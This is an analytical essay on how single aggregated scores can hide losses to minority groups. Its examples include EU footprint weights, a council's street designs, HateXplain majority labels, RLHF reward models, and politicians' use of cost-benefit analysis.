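The EU's weights combine how much each impact matters with how well analysts can measure it. According to the European Commission, climate change gets a robustness factor of 0.87 and toxicity 0.17. Multiplying these by factors for environmental relevance gives climate change a weight of 21% and toxicity about 2%. Without the robustness factors, climate change would count only about twice as much as toxicity, not ten times as much. There is a case for giving less weight to unreliable figures, but here it means that a harm counts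 for less because scientists understand it poorly, which few people would guess from the final score alone.

Commission experts working on an update to the method found that they needed to review its weighting. The EEB's *Environmental Footprint Methods* (2026), a position paper from a federation of environmental groups, says that nobody should rely on the final score alone. It objects that the score leaves out microplastics and does not adequately cover biodiversity, so a single figure looks more complete than it is. Better data could eventually answer this objection, but not ISO's objection that weights are value choices.

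The EEB still finds the method useful for locating the worst impacts in a product's life, and notes that the EU Ecolabel already uses it to develop criteria. If a future mandatory label shows the single score, the EEB wants it to show at least the three most relevant categories as well. This seems a reasonable compromise, though a label showing only three of the 16 categories could still omit the one on which a product does worst.

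### Looking for new options first

When no listed option satisfies everyone, a better option may be missing from the list. Suppose group 4 dislikes design A because it would send lorries past its homes, and the engineers find another route for them. The new design, E, scores 9, 9, 8 and 6. It dominates both A and B, so the council can drop those two without deciding how much each group counts. Group 4 still prefers C, but C now has the highest total only if group 4 counts more than 3.67 times as much as each other group. Before E was added, the threshold was 1.67 times.

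The council should look for such a design before it asks group 4 to accept a loss. If E is available, no set of positive weights can justify choosing A, so A's harm to group 4 would serve no purpose. Supporters of a single score and supporters of separate evaluations can agree on this, because the conclusion depends only on dominance. Antwerp found a similar solution when a tunnel replaced its planned bridge.

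Formal methods start from a fixed list of options, so people using them can forget to look for new ones. Munda (2003), in *Multicriteria Assessment*, recounts the view of Bernard Roy, the inventor of ELECTRE, that the final solution is more a creation than a discovery. Group 4's reasons for its low score are the natural place to start looking for a new option.

A new option can also move a loss to people who are not in the table. If the lorries now pass a neighbouring street, its residents need their own column, and if E costs another £1 million, so do taxpayers. Some conflicts will remain after any search, since better rules for a reservoir do not put more water in the river. The search also needs a deadline, because every group already prefers B to the present street, which stays as it is while the search continues.

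## Whether a combined score hides harm to minorities

If the council cannot find a better design, it may have to choose an option that leaves some people worse off. Critics of a single score fear that a council looking only at the total will do this without noticing. They worry about minority harm, which is a loss to a small group relative to its present state or a stated minimum.

### How small gains offset a large loss

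Suppose a share $p$ of the people affected lose $L$ points each and everyone else gains $g$ points. The mean changes by $(1-p)g - pL$, so it rises whenever

$$g > \frac{pL}{1-p}$$

With a loss of 10 points, the gains that everyone else needs are small:

| Share of people who lose 10 points | Gain that everyone else needs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.53 |
| 10% | 1.11 |
| 25% | 3.33 |

On a scale from 0 to 10, the mean score would rise even if 5% of residents dropped from 10 to 0, as long as everyone else gained slightly more than half a point. One person's ratings of the same street on two different days may differ by more than that.

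In the street example, group 4 is a quarter of the people and loses 3 points under design A. For A's mean to exceed the present street's mean of 5, the other three groups need to gain more than 1 point each on average. They gain 4, 4 and 3. Even if group 4 had scored A at 0, the bottom of the scale, A's mean would still have been well above 5.

Weighting groups by their size makes a small group's loss count for less. If group 4 made up 5% of residents and the other three groups were equal in size, A's mean would be 8.3 and B's 6.6. A's lead would grow from 0.5 to 1.7 points, although each member of group 4 would lose as much as before. In a majority vote, the size of their loss would not affect the result.

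### Hiding a loss and accepting one

Publishing the four columns reveals that A harms group 4. But a councillor who has read them may still vote for A, because the other groups gain 11 points between them and group 4 loses 3. That councillor has accepted the loss openly, so more disclosure will not help group 4. Its members have to argue that other people's gains do not justify the loss.

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he objected that utilitarianism applies to a whole society the reasoning one person uses to weigh their own gains and losses, and so "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". People go to the dentist because some pain now saves them worse pain later, but Group 4 would suffer for a benefit that goes to others. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that using people in this way fails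 to respect the fact that each has only one life.

Chappell and Meissner (2023) collect the utilitarian replies in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer point out that anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need already accepts that one person may bear a burden for another's benefit. David Brink adds that Rawls's own theory often demands such sacrifices from the wealthy. R. M. Hare argued that equal concern for separate people means giving equal weight to everyone's interests. Norcross (2008) complains in *Two Dogmas of Deontology* that critics often make Rawls's charge but rarely explain it. Hirose (2013) rejects the charge in *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons*.

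These replies refute the view that nobody may ever lose without compensation, which would give every well-off group a veto, but they do not show that a loss is acceptable whenever the total rises.

Chappell also replies that each person's happiness is a separate good, so a benefit to one person can outweigh a harm to another without cancelling it. The harm remains regrettable for the harmed person's sake. A utilitarian who agrees can rank the street designs by their totals, but also has a reason to publish group 4's loss and look for ways to soften it.

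### Limits on adding up small gains

Some philosophers accept adding up gains and losses across people, except when the gains are tiny and the loss is severe. T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and will suffer an hour of severe pain unless the station interrupts a football match. Most people think the station should rescue Jones no matter how many viewers are enjoying the match.

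Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, sets out three positions. Pure aggregation lets enough small benefits outweigh any harm. Anti-aggregation always satisfies the strongest individual claim. Limited aggregation counts weaker claims only if they are strong enough to be "relevant" to the strongest. Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, traces this last position to the judgements of many ethicists, who would save one life rather than any number of fingers, but would save a large enough number of arms rather than one life.

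*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) gives the most explicit version, a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person's claim to be helped is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. The decision-maker drops claims that are too weak compared with the strongest competing one, adds up the rest, weighted by strength, and chooses the option with the largest sum.

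This principle treats the two examples differently. When 5% of people lose 10 points and the rest gain 0.53, each gain is about a nineteenth of each loss, so a limited aggregationist could reasonably ignore the gains. The gains from design A are at least as large as group 4's loss, so they count, and A may still rank above the present street. The principle helps group 4 more when the council compares A with B. Group 4 would score 2 under A, which strengthens its claim, and B ranks above A if this makes each of group 4's points count more than 1.5 times as much as each of the other groups' points.

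Derek Parfit attacked the idea that some benefits are too small to count. Suppose the rule is to give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others an extra minute each. If a community of just over a million people applied this rule once for each member, everyone would gain a year. A year is about half a million minutes, so everyone would have gained about two years if the community had given everyone else the extra minute each time.

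Parfit's argument is strong when losses fall on different people each time. Suppose a town carries out 20 projects, each of which takes 10 points from 5% of residents and gives everyone else 1 point. If a different 5% lose each time, every resident loses 10 points once and gains 19 from the other projects, for a net gain of 9. If the same 5% always lose, they each lose 200 points while everyone else gains 20. The mean gain is 9 points in both cases, so a council that relies on this argument needs a record of who lost in earlier projects. Chappell and Meissner go further and argue that the small benefits are worth just as much in a one-off choice. That is a good argument about the benefits' total value, but it does not answer objections to how they are shared.

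Limited aggregation has another problem when a group's claims differ in strength, as they do in real stakeholder groups. Suppose a rescuer can save either one person from death or ten people from severe impairment, and ought to save the ten. Then ten people facing mild impairment join each side. Mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment but not to death. If each claim must be relevant to the strongest claim on the other side, the new claims count beside the dying person but not beside the ten, although they are identical. Tomlin considers comparing every claim with the strongest one on either side instead, but finds that this also gives very counter-intuitive results. Joe Horton argues that limited aggregation faces a "fatal dilemma" when groups combine or grow, which Hart disputes in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. For a council, limited aggregation is more useful as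 a warning about large losses and tiny gains than as a formula.

### Majority votes on hateful speech

Machine learning offers evidence on what merging opinions can hide, because developers routinely combine people's ratings before training a model on them. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and developers usually train on the majority's label.

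The crowdworkers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 405 of the 950 disputed test posts (42.6%), the only labels were "hateful" and "offensive". All three crowdworkers objected to those posts but disagreed about how bad they were.

Muhumuza and colleagues trained three versions of BERT, an older language model. The first learned from majority labels and the second from vote shares, where a 2–1 split became 67% and 33%. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged these outputs for its final prediction.

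| | Majority labels | Vote shares | Separate annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on undisputed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.2 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Confidence when wrong about a hateful/offensive split | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

All three models had an overall accuracy of about 69%, so a developer who checked only that figure would not have noticed the gap. The gap alone is weak evidence of harm, because the "correct" label for a disputed post is uncertain. The confidence scores are more worrying, because on disputed posts the model trained on majority labels gave its mistakes much higher confidence scores than the model trained on separate annotators' labels did. Keeping the annotators separate during training did not improve accuracy on these posts, perhaps partly because the model averaged their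 opinions again at the end.

To check whether the crowdworkers disagreed because some of them read carelessly, Muhumuza and colleagues compared the words that crowdworkers had highlighted to justify their labels. They measured overlap by dividing the number of words that both people highlighted by the number that either did. Among pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, 73.1% had an overlap of at least 0.3, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who disagreed and 0.568 for pairs who agreed, which is not a significant difference. Many people therefore seem to have noticed the same words but judged them by different standards.

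However, three annotators per post are too few to separate differing standards from noise. A 2–1 split may mean that one person has a stricter standard or misread the post. The study shows that majority labels conceal disagreement, but without data on the annotators' backgrounds, it can't show whether the outvoted people belong to minority communities.

### One reward model for many people

Developers of chatbots merge opinions in a similar way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$, so that differences in score predict how often people prefer one answer to another:

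$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats. Under the formula, the direct answer scores about 0.41 higher. The difference would be the same if every annotator slightly preferred directness and chose the direct answer 60% of the time, so the score doesn't show whether a group of people wanted something else.

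Training can then widen the lead. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that in an idealised version of the method, the chatbot's probability of giving an answer $y$ after training is proportional to its earlier probability times $e^{\beta r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ sets how hard the developers push for high scores. If both answers were equally likely at first, the chatbot gives the direct one 60% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, 88% when it is 5 and 98% when it is 10, so at the highest setting the 40% who prefer the other answer hardly ever get it.

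Halpern and colleagues also show that a reward model with unlimited data and complete freedom to score each answer resembles the Borda voting rule. It ranks answers by their Borda scores, where an answer's score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. This ranking tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over polarising ones, which gives minorities some protection.

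In the street example, a Borda count gives an option one point for each option that a group ranks below it and half a point for each tie. A gets 12 points, B 11.5, D 8, C 5.5 and the present street 3. B does well as a compromise, but A still wins, and would get the same 12 points if group 4 scored it 0 instead of 2. The result also depends on which other options are on the list. If the council added a near-copy of B that every group ranked just below B, B would beat A by 15.5 to 15. This is a practical problem for reward models too, because chatbots often produce near-copies of the same answer.

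Some of the missing information cannot be recovered later. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises comparisons for not recording how strong a preference is or the reasons for it. The product rule, for example, depends on how strong people's preferences are. With one comparison per person, an even split between people with strong opposing views looks the same as a population that doesn't care. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish these cases under mild conditions.

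### Evidence from coffee and from Malaysia

A test with coffee ratings shows that an average can rise while some groups do worse. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people. They turned the ratings into one simulated comparison per training participant and trained several learning methods on these comparisons. They then used other participants' ratings to check how well each method served six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise.

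Two methods learned one way of serving coffee to the whole population. Both raised average satisfaction above that from randomly chosen coffee, but lowered it for several groups. For each group, the researchers divided the satisfaction available from the best fixed mix of coffees by the satisfaction the method achieved, so 1 matches the best mix and higher ratios are worse. The worst-served group's ratio averaged 1.28 under the standard population-wide method, 1.12 with random coffee and 1.08 under a new method that could serve groups differently. The researchers chose some groups because their tastes differed from the average, so the test shows that the problem can happen but doesn't measure how common it is.

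Keeping only the winning answer can also discard others that most raters accept. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged chatbot answers to 107 questions on topics such as religion, language and work. Each question had three answers, and three participants said whether each was acceptable. For 85 questions (79%), at least two answers had majority support. The third answer in the set won only 14 times but had majority support on 73 questions.

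The 79% figure is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that some discarded answers reflected a coherent point of view. But discarding an answer doesn't necessarily harm anyone, since someone who accepts both answers may lose little when the chatbot gives only one.

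### After max-min training

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a remedy called MaxMin-RLHF, which applies maximin to groups of annotators. Developers fit a separate reward model for each group, then train the chatbot to raise the lowest reward among the groups.

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that the method worked badly for small minorities. They repeated one of the original experiments, in which a majority preferred positive film reviews and a minority preferred concise ones. The minority had to make up about 20% of the population before the method served both groups about equally well. A small group supplies few comparisons, so its reward model is inaccurate, and the chatbot is trained on a poor estimate of what the group wants.

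Their alternative uses everyone's comparisons to learn traits that the groups share, and each group's own comparisons to learn how much that group values each trait. This raised win rates by up to 20% over the max-min method. It should help less when a minority cares about something that nobody else does, because the other groups' data then contain little information about it.

Other researchers have tried to collect better data. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes a method that uses AI simulators to label most comparisons and saves human labels for people who would otherwise be poorly represented. With human labels for 20% of comparisons, the method closed 75–86% of the gap in predictive performance between training on AI labels alone and training on people's true preferences.

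Another approach is to give different people different answers. Brodkey and colleagues' new method does this, as do methods that train several reward models or adapt one model to each user. This can avoid the conflict when people want different coffees or writing styles, but a council cannot build a different street for each group. In June 2026, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* noted that developers had not yet applied pluralistic methods to widely available models, and that there is a limit to how pluralistic a single model can be.

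### Reporting losses beside the total

Defenders of a single score can reply that the council should keep the total and publish more figures beside it. Next to A's mean of 7, an analyst could write that 25% of people lose 3 points each. In the example with 5% of people, the analyst would write that they lose 10 points each. Either note would show readers that the mean rose without everyone gaining.

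This is a good reply, and it exposes a loss better than changing the weights does. Giving group 4 twice the weight may change the winner, but a reader who sees only the new total still won't know whether anyone loses. A floor has the same problem unless the analyst lists the options it removed.

The report should also say whose satisfaction the total measures. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that anyone claiming to reflect diverse preferences must say whose preferences define success, such as those of a whole population, a country or a subgroup. A council that says "residents prefer A" should likewise say whether it means most residents, the average resident or every group of residents.

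### Mistaken and prejudiced objections

Some losses may deserve less weight because people's objections rest on error or prejudice. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that developers should not train AI systems to reflect every human value. They want systems to be competent while remaining accurate, honest and lawful, and to accommodate different values only when those requirements are met.

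In the street example, some residents might oppose a crossing because they wrongly believe it would cause more collisions. Others might oppose a bus stop because they don't want people from a poorer district to visit. The council can answer the first objection with evidence and refuse to count the second. But a majority can also be mistaken or prejudiced, and its views carry more weight in a mean. The council should therefore judge an objection by its reasons, however many people raise it.

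In the HateXplain data, where three people label each post, an outvoted annotator could be a bigot who sees nothing wrong with a slur, or the only one who recognises it. Muhumuza and colleagues cite 2023 research finding that when the people a post targets are a minority of the annotators, modelling their ratings separately recovers information that the majority vote discards. They suggest recruiting annotators from the targeted communities, with pay and mental-health support, but warn that this exposes them to more abuse.

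### Noise in small groups

Reports on small groups can also be wrong because too few people answered. Suppose the council surveys 400 residents, including 20 from a group that makes up 5% of the town, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 2. The margin of error is about 0.2 points for the whole sample and 0.9 for the small group. A 10-point loss would be obvious, but the council could easily miss a loss of half a point. In Brodkey and colleagues' error bounds, too, halving the error for a group takes roughly four times as much data.

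Checking many groups produces false alarms. If an analyst runs independent tests on 20 groups, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when no group is worse off. Lowering the risk to 0.25% per test reduces this chance to 5%. But the analyst would then report a loss in a group of 20 people only if it reached about 1.4 points, instead of 0.9.

Noise is a particular problem for rules based on the worst-off group's score. If 20 groups all have a true mean of 6 and the analyst surveys 20 people from each, the lowest measured mean will be about 5.2 on average. A rule such as maximin will therefore often respond to a difference that doesn't exist.

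Analysts can reduce the risk by choosing the groups before they look at the results. Brodkey and colleagues set aside about a tenth of their data for choosing groups and tested the methods on the rest. Analysts can also publish the margin of error and interview more members of any group with a worrying result. Leaving out small groups because their figures are uncertain would be a mistake, since the mean is most likely to hide their losses.

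### Minorities that separate columns miss

Showing scores side by side can still hide harm to minorities, because each group's score is usually an average too. Group 1's score of 9 for design A could mean that 90% of its members gave it a 10 and 10% gave it a 0. If every member scores the present street at 5, that 10% loses more than anyone in group 4 appears to. Similarly, a single column for cyclists can hide harm to the cautious ones.

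The developers of MAMCA have tried to deal with this. *The Multi-Actor Multi-Criteria Analysis (MAMCA) for Mass-Participation Decision Making* (Huang, Mommens and colleagues, 2021) describes a version for large groups, such as citizens, that one or two representatives cannot speak for. People rate the importance of each criterion from 0 to 5 in an online survey. The software averages the ratings to get the group's weights, reports their standard deviations, and lets the analyst compare subgroups defined by answers to questions about income, age or car ownership.

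An invented case about home deliveries used 50 survey responses from a student role-play to represent citizens' views, for demonstration only. Ease of getting around the city had one of the two highest weights and one of the two lowest standard deviations, so it looked like a shared priority. But when the researchers split the group, car owners ranked it as the most important criterion and everyone else ranked it as the least important. The example shows why a measure of spread is not enough to detect disagreement between groups. The researchers found the split by grouping respondents by car ownership, and would have missed it if they had grouped them only by age.

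Participants can also rate the options themselves. The software then ranks options by the group's mean rating minus its standard deviation, which penalises options that divide people. Applying this formula to the four columns of the street table gives B 6, D 5.3, the present street 5, C 4.3 and A 4.1. A drops from first to last, but C, which leaves nobody worse off, also falls below the present street. Huang and colleagues advise using these scores only as a reference.

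The table leaves out people who belong to no listed group. In Antwerp, two action groups supplied most of the evidence for the city's column, so residents who shared neither group's concerns had no obvious place in it. A mean from a random survey can give a little weight to people the analyst never thought to list, because they can still be in the sample.

Listing more groups soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no traits, such as owning a car or having children, produce up to 1,024 combinations, more than a survey of 400 people could fill. The analyst can instead start with the respondents who score a design below the present street and look for what they have in common. This could find the unhappy tenth of group 1 without anyone naming them in advance. However, some apparent losers will be people who filled in the form carelessly, and the method will miss people the survey never reached.

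## What decision-makers do with visible disagreement

Printing group 4's score of 2 beside the other scores protects group 4 only if councillors read it and let it affect their choice. Most of the evidence on whether people do this comes from designers who tried new software and politicians who described how they work.

### Four cyclists and a driver

*StreetDesignAI* (Wang, Nader and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that shows road designers how different cyclists might experience the same street. The designer picks a real location, and a language model plays four cyclists, ranging from a fearless daily rider to someone who doesn't cycle because it seems too dangerous. Each simulated cyclist rates the street from 1 to 10 for safety, comfort and overall quality, and gives reasons. The model also lists good and bad points for a driver. The designer can then widen the cycle lane, paint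 it green or add bollards, see a picture of the altered street and get new ratings. The program keeps the four cyclists' ratings separate and highlights where the cyclists disagree, why they disagree and which conflicts seem impossible to remove on that street.

Wang and colleagues tested the program with 14 practitioners, four academics and eight students. Each of the 26 redesigned one street with the program and another with ChatGPT, in varying order, and answered questions on a five-point scale.

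| | Before the study | After the chatbot | After StreetDesignAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of new perspectives | not asked | 3.46 | 4.04 |
| Ability to identify different cyclists' needs | 3.27 | 3.73 | 4.12 |
| Confidence in turning needs into designs | 3.27 | 3.81 | 4.19 |
| Intention to use the tool at work | not asked | 2.88 | 3.62 |

The gap in understanding was statistically significant (p = 0.031, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time), and so was the gap in intention to use the tool. For confidence, Wang and colleagues compared each tool only with the answers from before the study. The rise to 4.19 was significant and the rise to 3.81 narrowly missed significance. They didn't test the 0.38-point difference between the two tools, so these results don't show that the program led to higher confidence than the chatbot.

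A mean would have hidden a conflict in the simulated ratings. Across 78 ratings of existing streets and new designs, the two confident cyclists gave average overall scores of 6.9, the cautious one 5.6 and the most reluctant one 3.0. The mean of those four figures is 5.6, which could suggest that all four found the streets and designs mediocre. The participants' designs did not improve the reluctant cyclist's average safety score, which was 3.74 for existing streets and 3.67 for the new designs.

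Designers who saw a low score did not always try to raise it. One participant planned to find the cheapest design that scored above 7 for the first three cyclists, with no minimum for the fourth. That may be reasonable, since some people will never ride beside traffic, but the designer was using a display meant to draw attention to everyone's needs to help decide whose needs to drop. Wang and colleagues also noticed that experienced cyclists paid more attention to the fearless rider's comments, and that participants tended to rely on the scores even when the written reasons were more informative.

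The study is weak evidence for side-by-side presentation. Participants rated their own understanding and confidence, but nobody judged whether their designs were better. The program also differed from the chatbot in several ways, including buttons for altering the street and a page for comparing designs. No participant saw the same ratings merged into one score, so keeping them separate may have made no difference.

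The simulated cyclists are also unproven. Wang and colleagues trained the language model on about 12,400 street ratings from 427 cyclists, but did not check whether its ratings matched those of real cyclists on streets outside the training data. The simulated reluctant cyclist may be the least reliable, because it represents people who don't cycle but was trained on cyclists' ratings. Pedestrians, children and wheelchair users had no simulated representative.

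### Objections to a city website

A randomised experiment gives better evidence that hearing objections changes what designers do. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) asked 45 design students to redesign a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, a third of the students reviewed their work unaided, a third worked through written prompts about conflicts between stakeholders, and a third received eight objections from an AI agent on behalf of people such as city staff and older residents. Everyone then revised their draft.

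| | Unaided review | Written prompts | AI objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| "Reconsidered what makes a design effective" (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| "Changed my design thinking" (1–7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

Students who used the prompts made more edits than those who reviewed unaided, by 0.95 standard deviations, and students who used the agent made more by 1.45. These effects are large, but Han and Martelaro expect the true effects to be smaller because each group had only 15 students. The number of edits did not differ significantly between the agent and the prompts, so thinking about stakeholders' conflicts may have mattered more than arguing with software about them.

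The prompts also reduced the number of new ideas by about one standard deviation. One student said wondering whether stakeholders would approve had "brought all those ideas down". This is a drawback if a council hopes that group 4's objections will lead to a better street design. The agent's objections were more specific, and some students answered them with new features, but the number of new ideas did not differ significantly between the agent and the prompts.

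Students who worked with the agent could also mark ideas they no longer wanted criticized. Eleven of the 15 did so, sometimes to protect a plan to use AI or a chatbot. Nobody outside the experiment judged the final proposals, and the three groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought their designs served diverse users.

### How politicians use a single score

Unlike students redesigning a city's website as an exercise, politicians answer to voters. *Some Norwegian Politicians' Use of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Nyborg, 1996) reports interviews with all 16 people who sat on the Norwegian parliament's transport committee in 1993, when it dealt with a plan for about 120 road projects. For most new projects, the plan gave a cost-benefit ratio, a single score across criteria. Analysts put a price on effects such as saved time and accidents, added them up and divided the total by the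 investment cost. A ratio above 1 meant the project was "socially profitable".

None of the 16 ranked projects automatically by this ratio. Three thought it could ideally give something close to a final verdict, but all had reservations. Eleven treated it as a way to pick out projects that needed a closer look, and one of them called it an "alarm signal". Four of those eleven were so sceptical that Nyborg doubts the ratio influenced them much even for this purpose. The other two did not use it. The plan contained 17 new projects with ratios below 1, costing more than 2 billion kroner in total, and only one committee member objected to any of them.

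The members relied much more on information about local conflicts. Nyborg gave them a short description of a proposed bridge to the island of Vassøy, near Stavanger, with a ratio of 1.3. Ten said this was not enough to judge the project, five could form a preliminary view and one was satisfied. When she asked what else they needed, 13 wanted to know what local people thought. Some saw local people as experts who would spot problems the analysts had missed. Others thought Parliament should not overrule them. One member said Parliament would not discuss a project unless it caused local conflict.

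Including more effects in the score did not make it more persuasive. When Nyborg added accidents and noise to the calculation, the ratio fell to 1.17. One politician who had rejected the first figure accepted the second, but three who had been more or less content with the first found the second too speculative.

Only one member's stated priorities matched the prices in the analysis, and 12 members' priorities differed from them considerably. Nine members did not consider saved time important, although it was by far the largest benefit in the calculation. Members also disagreed about whether some effects were good or bad. One thought that a nice bridge could be like a piece of jewellery in the landscape, while another disliked bridges. No set of prices could have represented them all, and Nyborg argues that the further politicians' values are from those built into the analysis, the less useful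 it is to them. Support for the method roughly followed the political spectrum and was strongest on the right.

The interviews took place two years after the decisions, and many members no longer remembered individual projects. But the interviews suggest that these politicians wanted to know who objected and why, which side-by-side presentation shows. They got this information from site visits and about 70 hearings in two months. For effects on business, which most considered important, they depended almost entirely on lobbyists and interested parties. Unorganised groups can easily go unheard this way. A table with a column for every affected group could correct this, provided that the analyst asks these groups for their views.

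### Later interviews in Norway and the Netherlands

Norwegian planners later tried to give the committee broader choices. Ravlum and Stenstadvold (1997) found that members had become less preoccupied with individual projects but still did not start from goals and compare ways of reaching them, as the planners had hoped they would. By 2001 the national plan outlined several alternative strategies for the whole transport system. Members told Ravlum and Stenstadvold (2001) that these were too theoretical and apolitical, and they were mainly interested in other issues and effects. Politicians may likewise ignore a Pareto front or a table of evaluations if it compares options on things they don't argue about.

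Sager and Sørensen compared four rounds of interviews between 1995 and 2004 and found deep scepticism about cost-benefit analysis. Members nevertheless agreed to give up control of most road projects in return for a strategic overview, but then could not use the overview to change the government's priorities. Swedish politicians may be more receptive. In 2004 interviews mentioned by Sager and Sørensen, six members of the Swedish transport committee all thought the analysis necessary, although some would use it only to separate very good projects from clearly inferior ones.

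In the Netherlands, 28 politicians and 10 senior civil servants described how politicians had used cost-benefit analysis for transport projects between 2003 and 2014. None of the politicians had relied on it alone, and most could not think of a project on which it had reversed their opinion. Many admitted to praising an analysis when it supported their view and attacking it when it didn't. Some preferred conversations to reports, and many suspected that the ministry had influenced the results. For two large road projects in 2014, members of parliament received the analyses only one and three working days before the debate, several weeks after parties normally settle their positions.

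Scores mattered more when money was short. During the budget cuts of 2010, ministers cancelled some projects because of their poor scores, and one former finance minister had tried to stop every large project that had a negative analysis.

Decision-makers could use separate evaluations to defend positions they already hold, as happens with cost-benefit ratios. A councillor who already favours design A could quote group 1's score of 9 and never mention group 4, while an opponent could do the reverse. Each could then point to the column the other had left out. This would make it harder to hide behind the analysis, as Stirling hopes, but the columns might still not have helped anyone decide.

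### Where simple formulas beat judgement

Defenders of a single score can argue that politicians who ignore formulas would make better decisions if they used them. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed studies that compared people's predictions with those of simple weighted sums. In one study, people's predictions of the grades of graduate students at the University of Illinois had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Adding up the same information with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.60, and even random weights with the right signs gave 0.51.

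Later reviews confirmed the pattern. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues examined 136 comparisons of formulas and experts, mostly from medicine and psychology. They found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and that experts did clearly better in only a small minority of the studies. In a 2013 review of hiring and admissions, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues found that judgements of job applicants correlated at 0.28 with later job performance, compared with 0.44 for a formula that used the same information.

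Formulas outperform human judgment partly because people are inconsistent. An admissions tutor, for example, may give test scores more weight in the morning than in the afternoon. A council comparing dozens of options on nine criteria probably has the same problem, so a formula could help it apply its own priorities consistently.

But the studies could identify the better method only because each student eventually got a grade. When interests conflict, there is no true value to check against, so a formula's record at predicting grades doesn't show that it correctly weighs group 4's loss against the other groups' gains.

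Equal weights also work well in prediction for a reason that fails on a Pareto front. Test scores and past grades tend to rise together, so students who do well on one set of weights usually do well on another. Suppose two measures have the same spread and a correlation of $r$. One formula gives the first measure twice the weight of the second, and another formula does the reverse. The correlation between the two formulas' totals is

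$$\frac{4+5r}{5+4r}$$

| Correlation between the measures | Correlation between the two totals |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0 |

Dawes's evidence that rough weights are good enough doesn't apply to the choice among street designs A, B and C. The choice of weights hardly matters when the measures rise together, but once an analyst has removed the dominated designs, the groups' scores move in opposite directions. From A to B to C, group 1's scores fall from 9 to 7 to 5, while group 4's rise from 2 to 6 to 9.

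Dawes also described a case in which a formula helped with a conflict of values. In the 1970s, police in Denver wanted bullets that were better at stopping attackers, and civil liberties and minority groups objected that the proposed ones would cause worse injuries. Researchers asked policymakers how much stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders should count, and asked ballistics experts to rate a range of bullets on all three. They then combined the ratings with equal weights. The bullet with the best score was better than the old one on all three, and the city council and the other parties accepted it.

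Separating values from facts let the parties in Denver stop arguing about two bullets and consider many. The chosen bullet dominated the old one, so nobody had to accept a loss compared with the present. The formula's success there is therefore weaker evidence about cases like design A, where the highest total leaves one group worse off.

### Overload, false balance and trust

Showing more options and more scores may overwhelm people, though the evidence is mixed. In 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported an experiment with a jam-tasting table in a Californian grocery shop, where 30% of the shoppers who stopped bought a jam when the table held 6 kinds, but only 3% did when it held 24. Other researchers often failed to find such an effect. Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants in 2010 and found an average effect of 0.02 standard deviations,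 which is practically zero.

The average hides differences between situations. In 2015 Alexander Chernev and colleagues analysed 99 results from 7,202 participants and found that large selections cause more trouble when the options are hard to compare or people are unsure what they want. Both conditions apply to a council looking at hundreds of undominated designs. Reading a table of three designs and four groups is a much smaller task, and the jam experiments give little reason to think it would overwhelm anyone.

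The type of chart may not matter much either. Evanthia Dimara and colleagues reported an experiment in 2018 in which people chose holiday packages using parallel coordinates, a scatterplot matrix or a table with graphical bars. The three were similar on most measures, but people decided faster with the table. The researchers judged each choice by how well it matched the importance the person had said they gave to price and other features. This is a fair test of one person's choice, but a council whose members disagree about importance would have to agree on the weights before using it.

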